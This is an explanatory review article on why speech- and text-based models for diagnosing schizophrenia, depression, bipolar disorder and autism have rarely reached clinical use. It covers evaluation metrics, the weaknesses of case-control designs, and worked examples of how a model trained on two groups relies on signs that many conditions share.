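# Why language-based psychiatric prediction models have rarely reached clinical use, and how clinical needs should shape their design

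## What these models do and how they are judged

A language-based prediction model is a computer program that estimates some aspect of a person's mental health from what they have said or written. The estimate may be a diagnosis, the severity of a symptom such as low mood, or the risk of an event such as a relapse. Researchers have built such models for schizophrenia, depression, bipolar disorder, autism and other conditions. Part of the motive is a shortage of care. Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing ELLIPS*, cite estimates that one person in eight has a psychiatric condition and that only about a tenth of those people can get mental health services. Most of the models have not moved beyond research.

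### Why diagnosis depends on language

A physician who suspects a heart attack can order a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In psychiatry, according to *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* (2026), no biomarker (a measurable biological sign) has yet been validated for routine diagnosis of the broad syndromes. Psychiatrists order scans, blood tests and drug screens mostly to rule out physical causes. According to *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (2025), the diagnosis then rests on an interview and a mental state examination, in which the clinician notes the patient's attention, memory, mood, perception and use of language. Two psychiatrists may well diagnose the same patient differently.

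This could change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes including biomarkers in a later edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM), the association's handbook of diagnoses.

Some of the DSM's criteria describe things a clinician hears directly. For schizophrenia, the fifth edition (DSM-5) requires at least two of five symptoms over a month: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, grossly disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and "negative" symptoms, meaning a loss of emotional expression or drive. At least one must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. The clinician infers disorganised thinking from answers that miss the question, jumps between unrelated topics and, rarely, speech that nobody can follow. Mild disorganisation does not count, because it is common and can mean many things.

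Speech also appears in the criteria for mood episodes. Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues (2026), in *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder*, quote the DSM-5, which describes speech in mania as "rapid, pressured, loud and difficult to interrupt" and includes slowed speech, longer pauses before answering and a quieter, less varied voice in its description of depression. They add that this sets speech apart from the other signals that phones and wristbands collect. For example, slowed speech is part of the definition of depression, whereas a step count is only indirectly related to it.

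### From a recording to a prediction

Researchers feed these models four kinds of material. Voice recordings preserve how a person sounds, while transcripts keep only the words. Online posts, from sites such as Reddit and Twitter, are plentiful, but their writers can edit them before anyone reads them, which is one reason Zaher and colleagues left such texts out of their review. Clinical notes contain a professional's words about the patient, so a model that uses them starts from someone else's interpretation.

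Whether speech predicts an outcome can depend on how researchers obtain it. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies, most of them on depression. In 54 of these, participants performed a set task such as reading a passage aloud, holding a vowel or describing a picture; 16 used freer talk, and three captured speech during everyday life. In one of the studies, a picture description predicted loneliness but free storytelling by the same participants did not.

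In the oldest approach, researchers decide what to measure. Software extracts the number and length of pauses, the speaking rate, the loudness, and the average and spread of pitch from a recording. It might also count pronouns or measure the complexity of clauses in a transcript. A popular measure is coherence between sentences. The software converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors of neighbouring sentences. A value near 1 means the sentences are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they are largely unrelated. *Clinical psychopathology-based early relapse prediction model using speech and language in psychosis* (2025) notes that high similarity may reflect repetitive word use, so a high score is not always a healthy sign.

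Each person's measurements then go into a classifier, a statistical procedure that researchers have fitted to data from people with known diagnoses. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* (2026), a typical example, covers Japanese interviews with 104 patients with schizophrenia and 101 healthy controls, who had no psychiatric diagnosis. Software extracted 76 features from the transcripts. In free conversation, the patients used fewer adverbs and fewer of the particles that mark a noun's grammatical role, and their words were more alike in meaning. These features gave an area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) of 0.87, which means that a randomly chosen patient has an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen healthy control. Random guessing would give 0.5.

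More recent models leave more of the choice of features to the computer. A neural network trained on a large body of speech or text turns each recording or transcript into a vector of learned features, which a classifier then uses. These features are hard to interpret. One study in Uy and colleagues' review examined vectors used to classify depression and found that they mainly reflected the speaker's sex and identity. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can leave even more to the computer. Researchers can retrain one on clinical examples or ask it, in ordinary words, which diagnosis a transcript suggests. Rocca and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because a model that has already learned general patterns of language needs far fewer clinical examples, which are scarce.

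### Four conditions and how they sound

Schizophrenia is a psychotic disorder, in which a person loses touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, often with disordered thinking and a loss of drive. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* (Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 45 patients spoke more slowly than 35 healthy people, paused more and varied their pitch less. Patients also converse differently. *Expressive pragmatic language in mood and psychotic disorders* (Meister, Sellier Silva and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies, most of them on schizophrenia, and expressed each gap between patients and healthy controls in standard deviations. The gap was 1.37 for cooperativity, which means giving a listener the right amount of clear, relevant information. For coherence it was only 0.36, small enough that most patients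 fall within the ordinary range of healthy speakers. Too few studies measured both in the same people to rank them with confidence. Coherence is easier to automate, but cooperativity, which showed the larger gap, still needs human raters.

Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania (unusually high mood and energy) and usually of depression, with periods of normal mood in between. Zaher and colleagues found that manic speech tends to be pressured, with derailment, grammatical errors and repeated words, while depressed speech has more personal pronouns and less speech overall. On many measures, people with bipolar disorder fell between healthy people and people with schizophrenia, which the reviewers call a possible "ladder of severity". Some signs seem to persist between episodes. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.916 for bipolar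 disorder against healthy controls, and good separation even for patients in remission. Telling mood states apart was harder, and only depression and normal mood were distinguished from each other better than chance.

Major depression is low mood or loss of interest that lasts for weeks or longer, usually with changes in sleep, energy and concentration. It is by far the best studied of the four in voice research. The typical signs in Uy and colleagues' review are slower speech, more or longer pauses, a quieter voice, a lower or flatter pitch, and more self-focused and less positive wording. These findings recur across countries and types of recording, though not in every study.

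Autism, unlike the other three, is a developmental condition. It involves lasting differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. According to *Acoustic analysis of vowel production in adults with autism spectrum disorder* (Georgiou and Paphiti, 2026), earlier studies found a higher and more variable pitch on average, but results vary with age, language and task. The paper's own comparison of 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic speakers of Cypriot Greek found differences in particular vowels but no uniform "autistic voice". If anything, the autistic adults had clearer voices, with less noise. *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD* (2025), by contrast, reports breathier, higher, more variable and louder voices in autistic children. These effects were all small, but none appeared in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder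 (ADHD).

These lists overlap considerably. Reduced pitch range appears in both depression and schizophrenia. Greater pitch variability and loudness appear in both bipolar disorder and autism, although the bipolar finding in Lombardo and colleagues' review comes from a study with only 14 bipolar patients. Long pauses are even less specific. *Impact of Amazonian dance on speech performance in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026) lists depression, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease among the conditions in which researchers have observed them. The overlap also appears within a single diagnosis. In *Turn-taking fluency in free conversations with individuals diagnosed with schizophrenia* (2025), patients with higher depression ratings paused for longer, with a correlation of about 0.6. So a slow, flat voice may be decent evidence that a person is unwell but poor evidence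 of which illness they have. A diagnosis-specific marker would have to distinguish one condition from other conditions as well as from health.

The evidence for such markers is also uneven across diagnoses. Of the 51 studies in Meister and colleagues' full review, 48 had data on schizophrenia, four on depression and three on bipolar disorder.

### Scoring a model

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to a clinic and 100 of them have a certain condition. A model screens everyone and flags some of them.

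| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model clears | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 0.90. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 out of 170, or 0.47. Although sensitivity and specificity both look high, more than half of the people the model flags do not have the condition.

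Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 89% here. It is a poor measure when a condition is uncommon, because a model that classified everyone as negative would be 90% accurate.

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single figure, their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

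In the example, the F1 score is 0.59. Suppose the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is tested on 1,000 people of whom 500 have the condition, as in a study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy controls. It flags 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so its positive predictive value rises to 0.89 and its F1 to 0.84. An F1 score therefore means little unless one also knows what proportion of the people tested have the condition.

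Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each group. In the table, F1 is 0.94 for the 900 people without the condition, so macro F1 is 0.76. Researchers use macro F1 mainly for models that choose among several diagnoses, because it gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight. Random guessing scores about 0.5 with two groups of equal size and about 0.25 with four, so scores from the two kinds of task are not directly comparable.

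F1 is very common in machine learning but has a poor reputation among medical statisticians. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should give its best expected score to a model that outputs the correct probabilities, and it should either measure only statistical performance or properly weigh the harms of wrong answers. Only F1 met neither requirement. It also leaves out the people the model correctly clears, 810 of them in the table.

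A model usually outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. That makes calibration important. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 out of every 100 people who receive a probability of 30% have the condition. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but women at extremely high risk would be advised against the more extensive surgery.

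These figures also depend on who is in the test. Internal validation tests a model on people from the same population as its training data, while external validation tests it on people from a different place, time or setting. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 60 relied on repeated splits of their own data and two tested on independent data, so most published scores for voice models measure how well the models work on people and recordings like those they were trained on.

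### What counts as clinical use

The phrase "in clinical use" can mean that a regulator has authorised a model for sale as a medical device, that clinicians in some service use it routinely, or that researchers have shown that clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. None of these guarantees the others. An authorised product can go unused, and a hospital can adopt software that nobody has tested for its effect on patients.

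Good accuracy does not show that a model improves decisions either. Van Calster and colleagues argue that discrimination and calibration cannot by themselves justify using a model in practice, because they leave out the consequences of wrong predictions for people. There is very little direct evidence on how voice models affect decisions. Uy and colleagues' review of 68 studies includes one randomised trial, which measured voice features as a secondary outcome. Zaher and colleagues conclude that speech markers are not ready to guide diagnosis or relapse prediction in bipolar disorder, but they think repeated recordings of the same patient could soon help clinicians with assessment.

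Rocca and colleagues write that the field has failed to deliver systems with practical applicability, by which they seem to mean usefulness to clinicians. The main reason, they suggest, is that researchers have mostly built models for a task that does not match clinical work. A typical model is a binary classifier that separates people with one clear diagnosis and no complicating conditions from people with no psychiatric condition or symptoms. Clinicians, however, have to choose among many possible diagnoses with overlapping symptoms. Rocca and colleagues cite a study in which F1 reached 0.9 for some diagnoses on the two-group task but no more than 0.5 when the model had to tell several diagnoses apart. They also blame a lack of shared data on patients with different diagnoses.

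## Comparing one clear diagnosis with healthy people

The two-group task that Rocca and colleagues blame has long been used in medicine, where it is called a case-control study. Researchers recruit people who have a condition (the cases) and, separately, people who do not (the controls), then run the same test on everyone and count how often it gives the right answer. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues also call this a "two-gate" design, because the cases and controls come from two distinct populations.

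### Who takes part

This design needs patients whose diagnosis is not in doubt. Researchers usually confirm it with a structured interview, a fixed series of questions that follows the diagnostic manual, or have several clinicians discuss each patient until they agree. The strictest studies also exclude patients with a second condition that might affect how they speak or think. For example, Tang, Kriz and colleagues (2021), in *Natural language processing methods are sensitive to sub-clinical linguistic differences in schizophrenia*, recruited 20 stable outpatients with schizophrenia or the closely related schizoaffective disorder. A case conference had agreed on each diagnosis, and the study excluded people with an intellectual disability. Melshin, DiMaggio and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a look at your speech*, took some of their patients from a clinic for first episodes of psychosis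 and checked those diagnoses again after 6 to 12 months. Rechecking makes the labels more reliable, but a psychiatrist who meets such a patient for the first time has to decide without knowing how the symptoms will develop over the next year.

Controls must be healthy, and the criteria are often strict. In *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, de Boer, Voppel and colleagues (2023) accepted only controls with no past or current mental illness, which ruled out anyone who had recovered from depression years earlier. Melshin and colleagues rated 82 of their controls for symptoms, and all 82 got the lowest possible score for flat expression, social withdrawal and lack of spontaneity, a result few patients at a psychiatric clinic would get.

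Researchers then match the groups by choosing controls who resemble the patients in traits that affect speech but are unrelated to the illness. They usually match on age and sex, since both change the voice. De Boer and colleagues matched 142 patients with 142 controls from the same community on these two traits. Education is harder to match because psychosis often begins in the student years and cuts schooling short, so a lower level of education may be a result of the illness. In this Dutch study, the patients had less schooling than the controls, but the patients' parents did not have less than the controls' parents. In Tang and colleagues' study, the gap in schooling was more than two years, although adding education to the model did not change its accuracy.

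Medication is even harder to match, because healthy people do not take antipsychotics. de Boer and colleagues found that patients on drugs that bind more strongly to dopamine receptors paused longer, 0.28 seconds on average against 0.24. The dose made no difference. Some of the difference between patients and controls may therefore be due to medication.

A study of this kind tests only whether a computer can tell the speech of people who definitely have the condition from the speech of people who are definitely well. It gives no usable positive predictive value, because the researchers set the ratio of patients to controls.

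The main appeal of this design is that it needs few recordings. According to *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis* (Figueroa-Barra, Del Aguila and colleagues, 2022), about 0.7% of people develop schizophrenia at some point in their lives. De Boer and colleagues needed 284 recordings to include 142 of them, whereas recording members of the public at random would have taken about 20,000. The design also quickly shows whether speech contains any signal at all, before anyone pays for a larger study.

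### From predicting psychosis to recognising it

Case-control studies of automated speech analysis date back to at least 2007, when, according to Tang and colleagues, Elvevåg and colleagues used coherence scores to tell patients with schizophrenia from controls with 80 to 82% accuracy. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) instead interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who already had mild psychotic symptoms and followed them for up to two and a half years, during which five developed psychosis.

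The model used three measures from the first interview: the lowest coherence between any two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "that" and "which". These measures gave each person a point in three-dimensional space. The researchers drew the smallest convex shape that contained everyone who had not developed psychosis, and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it. To test the method, they left out one person at a time, drew the shape from the others and checked where that person fell. All 34 predictions were correct.

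A model built on clinicians' symptom ratings got 79%, less than the 85% it would have scored by predicting "no psychosis" for everyone. The perfect score should also be read with caution. Bedi and colleagues calculated that it was unlikely to be due to chance alone (less than 5%), but they had no separate group to test the model on, and they warned that a larger sample might well give a lower figure. With only five cases, misclassifying one of them would have cut the sensitivity to 80%.

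*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (2026), a systematic review, includes only three studies that tested this kind of prediction, by Bedi and colleagues, Corcoran and colleagues (79% accuracy) and Rezaii and colleagues (90%). More recently, *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 45-second recordings from 41 high-risk people in Singapore, 12 of whom developed psychosis. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.85, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.94. Tan and colleagues conclude only that such recordings might help predict who will recover.

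These studies are small, but everyone in them had symptoms, so they make the same comparison that a doctor in a high-risk clinic faces. Most of the field has made the easier comparison between people with one clear diagnosis and healthy people. Of the 12 speech studies in Lombardo and colleagues' review, ten dealt with a single disorder, five with schizophrenia and five with depression.

In the Dutch study, a good example of this type, de Boer and colleagues interviewed patients and controls on neutral topics, with a microphone fixed two centimetres from the mouth, and extracted 88 measures of pitch, loudness, voice quality and timing. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate the groups. It classified 86.2% of people correctly, with a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 87.2%. Shorter bursts of speech and longer pauses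 were among the strongest signs of schizophrenia.

In Chile, Figueroa-Barra and colleagues measured pauses, words, pronouns and coherence in interview transcripts. Their model distinguished healthy controls from 40 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 91% accuracy, from 44 patients with chronic schizophrenia with 81%, and from both groups together with 86%. The abstract gives the 86% as the figure for chronic schizophrenia alone. Oddly, the model recognised newly ill patients more easily than people who had been ill for 17 years on average. Figueroa-Barra and colleagues think that treatment had stabilised the chronic patients. Age could also explain the result, because the first-episode patients were 18 on average and the controls, who were chosen to resemble the chronic group, were 39. Adding age to the analysis made no significant difference for the two kinds of measure the researchers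 checked. The controls' interviews came from a study of Chilean Spanish and lasted 54 minutes on average, while the patients had psychiatric interviews that averaged 29 minutes. One of the 30 measures was the number of questions and answers per hour, which depends on the interviewer as much as on the patient.

The table sets these results beside the score that a model would get by putting everyone in the larger group.

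| Study | Patients | Healthy controls | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 20 | 11 | 87% | 65% |
| Figueroa-Barra and colleagues, first episode | 40 | 49 | 91% | 55% |
| Figueroa-Barra and colleagues, chronic | 44 | 49 | 81% | 53% |
| de Boer and colleagues | 142 | 142 | 86% | 50% |
| Melshin and colleagues | 227 | 92 | 88% | 71% |

Melshin and colleagues' patients were the most varied, ranging from people merely at risk to people who had been ill for over a decade. Their neural network, which learned directly from images of the sound, reached 88%. They also trained a random forest on the standard set of 88 acoustic measures, essentially the Dutch method, and it reached 71.4%, about the same as calling everybody a patient. The language and the recordings also differed from the Dutch study, so the variety of patients may not be the whole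 explanation, but the Dutch figure clearly does not carry over to every group of patients.

### Cases who diagnose themselves

Some researchers take their cases from the internet instead of recruiting patients. Deneault, Dumais and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, describe a study that compared 60,009 posts from a schizophrenia forum on Reddit with 425,341 posts from six forums unrelated to mental health. No hospital could supply that many transcripts, but nobody interviewed the people who wrote the posts. A contributor to a schizophrenia forum may be a patient, a worried parent or someone who suspects they are becoming ill.

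Other studies look for people who state online that they have a diagnosis. This is better evidence than belonging to a forum, but the person may be mistaken, and people who disclose a diagnosis publicly probably differ from those who keep it private. Controls who never mention a diagnosis may still have one. These studies also don't assess either group for other disorders, so cases that seem to have only one disorder may have several.

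Forums add a further difficulty because people on a schizophrenia forum write about schizophrenia. A classifier can do very well by detecting the subject of a post, without learning anything about how the illness changes language. Deneault and colleagues report that poor access to clinical diagnoses was a general weakness of this literature. Without them, a high score shows that the model's predictions match how people describe themselves, or merely which forum they chose.

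### The spectrum effect

Other medical tests have had the same problem. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can look better than it is, both at ruling a disease in and at ruling it out, unless the study covers a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. They gave two examples of tests that had raised hopes and then disappointed: carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses a dye to look for bacterial infection.

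The change in a test's measured accuracy when the mix of people changes is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Suppose a disease depends on some underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, and people above a threshold have the disease. The test measures the quantity with a little error. That error won't change the result for somebody far from the threshold, but it can for somebody close to it. So accuracy depends on how many people in the study are close to the threshold, and a study of severely ill patients and healthy volunteers has hardly any.

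Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this. When a fifth of the population had the disease and the quantity varied smoothly from person to person, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When people with and without the disease formed two separate groups, as can happen if cases come from a hospital and controls from the community, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

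False positives also have a more direct cause, which matters more for psychiatry. Few markers are specific to one disease. Doctors use the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but it can also be raised in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. Healthy volunteers have none of these conditions, so a study that compares them with heart patients will miss such false positives. Long pauses in speech can likewise occur in more than one condition.

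Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias" because accuracy really does differ between groups of people. On this view, the Dutch specificity of 87% may be correct for healthy people in Utrecht, but it would be a mistake to expect it in a psychiatric clinic.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests and concluded that using unrepresentative patients was among the flaws most likely to make a test look better than it was. Case-control studies overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. A test with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90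 has an odds ratio of 51. If the true ratio is a third of that, 17, and the sensitivity stays the same, the true specificity is 0.75.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) also found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. However, the size of the effect varies widely between tests, and all of this evidence comes from general medicine. It gives a reason to expect inflated scores for speech models, but it can't be used to correct a particular model's score.

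### A thousand referrals

An invented example shows how a lower specificity would affect a psychiatric service. Of 1,000 people whom doctors refer to it, 150 have schizophrenia. The other 850, unlike healthy volunteers, have conditions such as depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety and addiction, often more than one. A speech model with a sensitivity of 0.85 flags, on average, about 128 of the 150 people with schizophrenia. The number it flags among the other 850 depends on its specificity.

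| Specificity among the other 850 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, as measured on healthy people | 127.5 | 85 | 0.60 |
| 0.75, after a threefold correction | 127.5 | 212.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.55, if many other patients sound similar | 127.5 | 382.5 | 0.25 |

In the top row, three out of five flagged people have schizophrenia. In the bottom row, only one in four does, and the model flags more than half of all referrals. The result is still somewhat useful, since only about 5% of the people it does not flag have schizophrenia, compared with 15% of all referrals. But a psychiatrist would learn little from a flag that is wrong three times out of four. The model is the same in every row, so a researcher who tested it only against healthy controls would report 0.90 each time.

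The Chilean study suggests that a specificity of 0.55 may not be too pessimistic. Of its 40 first-episode patients, 28 turned out to have schizophrenia and 12 had other psychoses, half of them mood disorders. When Figueroa-Barra and colleagues tried to predict these diagnoses, the best model was right for 77.5% of patients, compared with 70% if schizophrenia had been predicted for everyone. The models based on symptom ratings and on language misclassified six of the 12 patients without schizophrenia, a specificity of about a half, and five of those six had mood disorders. Twelve people are far too few to settle the question, and all of them had psychosis, so they resembled patients with schizophrenia more closely than most referrals would. On the other hand, these models were trained on exactly this distinction, whereas a model trained to separate schizophrenia from healthy controls would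 not have been.

The example may also be too optimistic in keeping the sensitivity at 0.85. According to the 2013 review, flaws in study design tended to affect sensitivity more than specificity. Patients with doubtful diagnoses or several conditions are presumably harder to recognise than clear cases. The only way to know is to include such patients in the test, as researchers at Aarhus University did when they trained models on several diagnoses at once.

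### When the design is good enough

The case-control study still has legitimate uses. Hyde and colleagues accept it for the first evaluation of a test, and they used it to assess hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss is so rare at that age. It also suits screening, where most of the people tested are healthy. The psychiatric researchers mostly present their work as preliminary. de Boer and colleagues describe their research as a proof of concept and call for tests in differential diagnosis, and Tang and colleagues warn that their findings are neither definitive nor generalisable.

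It makes sense to start by comparing patients with healthy people, because a feature of speech that neither of two illnesses changes cannot distinguish those illnesses from each other. A negative result at this stage can spare researchers a harder study. For example, Tang and colleagues' first analysis suggested that patients' sentences followed from one another less predictably than controls' did. But the software had split sentences at unfinished words, which patients produced more often. When the researchers used the transcribers' sentence breaks instead, the difference was no longer significant. The study needed only 31 participants to expose this error, but that was too few to rule out a small real difference.

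Each new positive result adds less than the last. Elvevåg and colleagues reached an accuracy above 80% in 2007, and the studies in the table reached 81 to 91%. Another score of 87% would hardly change anyone's view of whether people with schizophrenia speak differently from healthy people. A case-control study can still be worth doing in a new language, as in Chile, or with a new kind of measurement. But it is not informative about whether a model could help with diagnosis, because the data don't include the people a psychiatrist might confuse with the cases.

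Researchers can also keep samples small without recruiting healthy volunteers. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes a design that begins with everyone whom doctors suspect of having a disease. Researchers find out who has it, then run the new test on the cases and a sample of the others. In a study of suspected blood clots in the leg, this gave estimates close to those from the full group. It also gave predictive values, because the size of the original group was known. A psychiatric clinic could similarly record everyone it assesses, wait for the diagnoses, and then transcribe only the patients with schizophrenia and a random share of the rest. This would limit the amount of transcription, which is slow when done by hand, and keep patients who are difficult to diagnose in the study.

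## What a two-group model learns: signs of illness or signs of a diagnosis

If a model can separate people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers, and this isn't due to a flaw such as recording the two groups with different microphones, it must be using a real difference between them. That difference might be specific to schizophrenia or common to many mental illnesses, and the model's score would be the same either way.

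### Signs that many conditions share

Long pauses are the best example of a shared sign. *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features* compares people with major depression, people with bipolar disorder and healthy people. The depressed patients spoke more slowly than the healthy group, paused longer and took longer to answer. The bipolar patients did not differ significantly from either group in speaking rate or pauses, so they probably fell somewhere in between. Only the delay before answering set the depressed patients apart from both other groups.

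One reason may be that pauses reflect poor attention. *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Methods for Automatic Prediction of Schizophrenia* describes a study by Cohen of patients with schizophrenia and patients with mood disorders. In both groups, worse attention correlated strongly with longer pauses, while the severity of psychiatric symptoms was almost unrelated to how patients spoke. If this is right, long pauses should appear in any condition that impairs attention.

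Anxiety is another shared sign. It often accompanies depression, schizophrenia and autism, and it is audible in the voice, as Hansen, Rocca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*. A model that in effect detects anxiety could therefore distinguish patients with any of the three conditions from controls quite well, as long as the controls are calm.

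A shared sign can still help with diagnosis if it is stronger in one condition than in another. In *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder*, which covers patients in periods of normal mood, pauses took up 30% of speaking time in the depression group and 19% in the bipolar group, although the two groups spoke at about the same rate. But the strength of a sign also depends on how ill somebody is, so a mild case of one condition may sound much like a severe case of another.

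How researchers measure a sign matters too. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports that depressed patients paused for a total of 47 seconds while telling a negative story, against 17 seconds for healthy people. But the patients' stories were also longer, 81 seconds against 31, and pauses took up nearly the same share of the time in both groups, 58% for patients and 56% for healthy people. A model given only total pause time would mostly be responding to the length of the story.

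Diagnosis-specific markers are harder to find. *Syntactic complexity and diversity of spontaneous speech production* lists invented words, and words that only approximate the intended one, among the typical signs of schizophrenia. For depression, it lists slow answers and little spontaneous speech. Invented words are a plausible marker specific to schizophrenia, but most patients presumably don't produce any in a short recording.

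Speech graphs are a more practical candidate. Software draws each word as a point and connects it to the word that follows, so a speaker who keeps returning to the same words produces loops. In *Speech Graphs Provide a Quantitative Measure of Thought Disorder in Psychosis*, measurements of these graphs distinguished schizophrenia from mania with a sensitivity and specificity of about 94%. Total scores on two standard symptom scales distinguished both patient groups from healthy people but did poorly at distinguishing the two groups from each other.

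Lombardo and colleagues conclude from their review that some mental illnesses have specific voice patterns, and give the flat, halting speech of schizophrenia as an example. But that example comes from comparisons with healthy people, and depressed people often speak that way too.

### A model with two signs

A small calculation shows why two-group training favours shared signs. Suppose software measures two signs in a person's speech, one shared by conditions A and B and one specific to A. Both signs average 0 in healthy people. The shared sign averages 1.5 in people with either condition, while the specific sign averages 0.5 in people with A and 0 in people with B. Within each group, the two signs vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

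A researcher recruits equal numbers of people with A and healthy controls and wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. For groups like these, the best rule multiplies each score by the gap between the groups on that sign and adds the results:

total = 1.5 × shared + 0.5 × specific

It then flags everyone whose total is above the midpoint between the healthy average and the average for A. The healthy average is 0 and the average for A is 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the cut-off is 1.25. The standard deviation of the total is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58. Each group's average is therefore 1.25 / 1.58 = 0.79 standard deviations from the cut-off, so 79% of each group falls on the correct side.

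People with B score 2.25 on average (1.5 × 1.5), well above the cut-off. The rule flags 74% of them as having A, compared with 21% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients have A and half have B, a flag would raise the probability of A from 50% to 52%.

A larger sample would not help, because this is already the best possible rule for the task the researcher set. It flags people with B because the training data contain nobody with B, so flagging them does not lower its accuracy on those data. A rule that used only the shared sign would be 77% accurate, so the specific sign adds only about one percentage point. In a study with 40 patients, a gain that small is easy to miss, and the trained model might ignore the specific sign.

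The best rule for telling A from B uses only the specific sign, and it is right 60% of the time. A model that had to sort equal numbers of people with A, people with B and healthy people could be right at most 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Training on two groups makes a model rely mainly on the shared sign, which researchers can fix by including people with B. But the specific sign is also weak, and only a better measurement would improve that.

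The result depends on the numbers. Suppose instead that people with A differ from healthy people by 0.5 on the shared sign and 1.5 on the specific sign, while people with B differ by 0.5 on the shared sign only. The best two-group rule for A is again 79% accurate, but now it flags only 26% of people with B. A two-group model can therefore be quite specific, but we can't tell whether it is from its accuracy against healthy people.

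There are examples of both kinds. In *Primary functional brain connections associated with melancholic major depressive disorder*, a classifier that used brain scans to separate depressed from healthy people did little better than chance on people with autism (55% accuracy) and worse than chance on people with schizophrenia (41%), so the signs it learned evidently did not carry over to those conditions. In speech, the answer seems to depend on which conditions are compared. *Exploring the ability of vocal biomarkers in distinguishing depression from bipolar disorder* reports an AUC of 0.77 for depression against health, 0.50 (chance) for depression against bipolar disorder, and 0.83 for depression against schizophrenia. *Relative importance of speech and voice features* reports 93% accuracy for schizophrenia against depression, with 20 people in each group.

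### Four groups instead of two

Hansen and colleagues, at Aarhus University in Denmark, measured how much performance falls when a model must choose among several diagnoses. Rocca worked on both this paper and the one by Rocca and colleagues, so the F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5 quoted in the latter almost certainly come from this study.

They pooled recordings of 420 Danish speakers: 67 people with major depression, 106 with schizophrenia, 46 with autism, and 201 controls matched on age, sex and socio-economic status. Everyone had watched eight to ten short animations of moving triangles and, after each one, described what had happened. In some animations the triangles drift at random. In others they seem to have intentions, for example when a large triangle tries to persuade a small one to leave an enclosure. Psychologists use the task to study how people understand other minds. It also suits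 speech research because people talk fairly freely about the same subject, so a model can't tell the groups apart by topic, as it can with posts from a schizophrenia forum.

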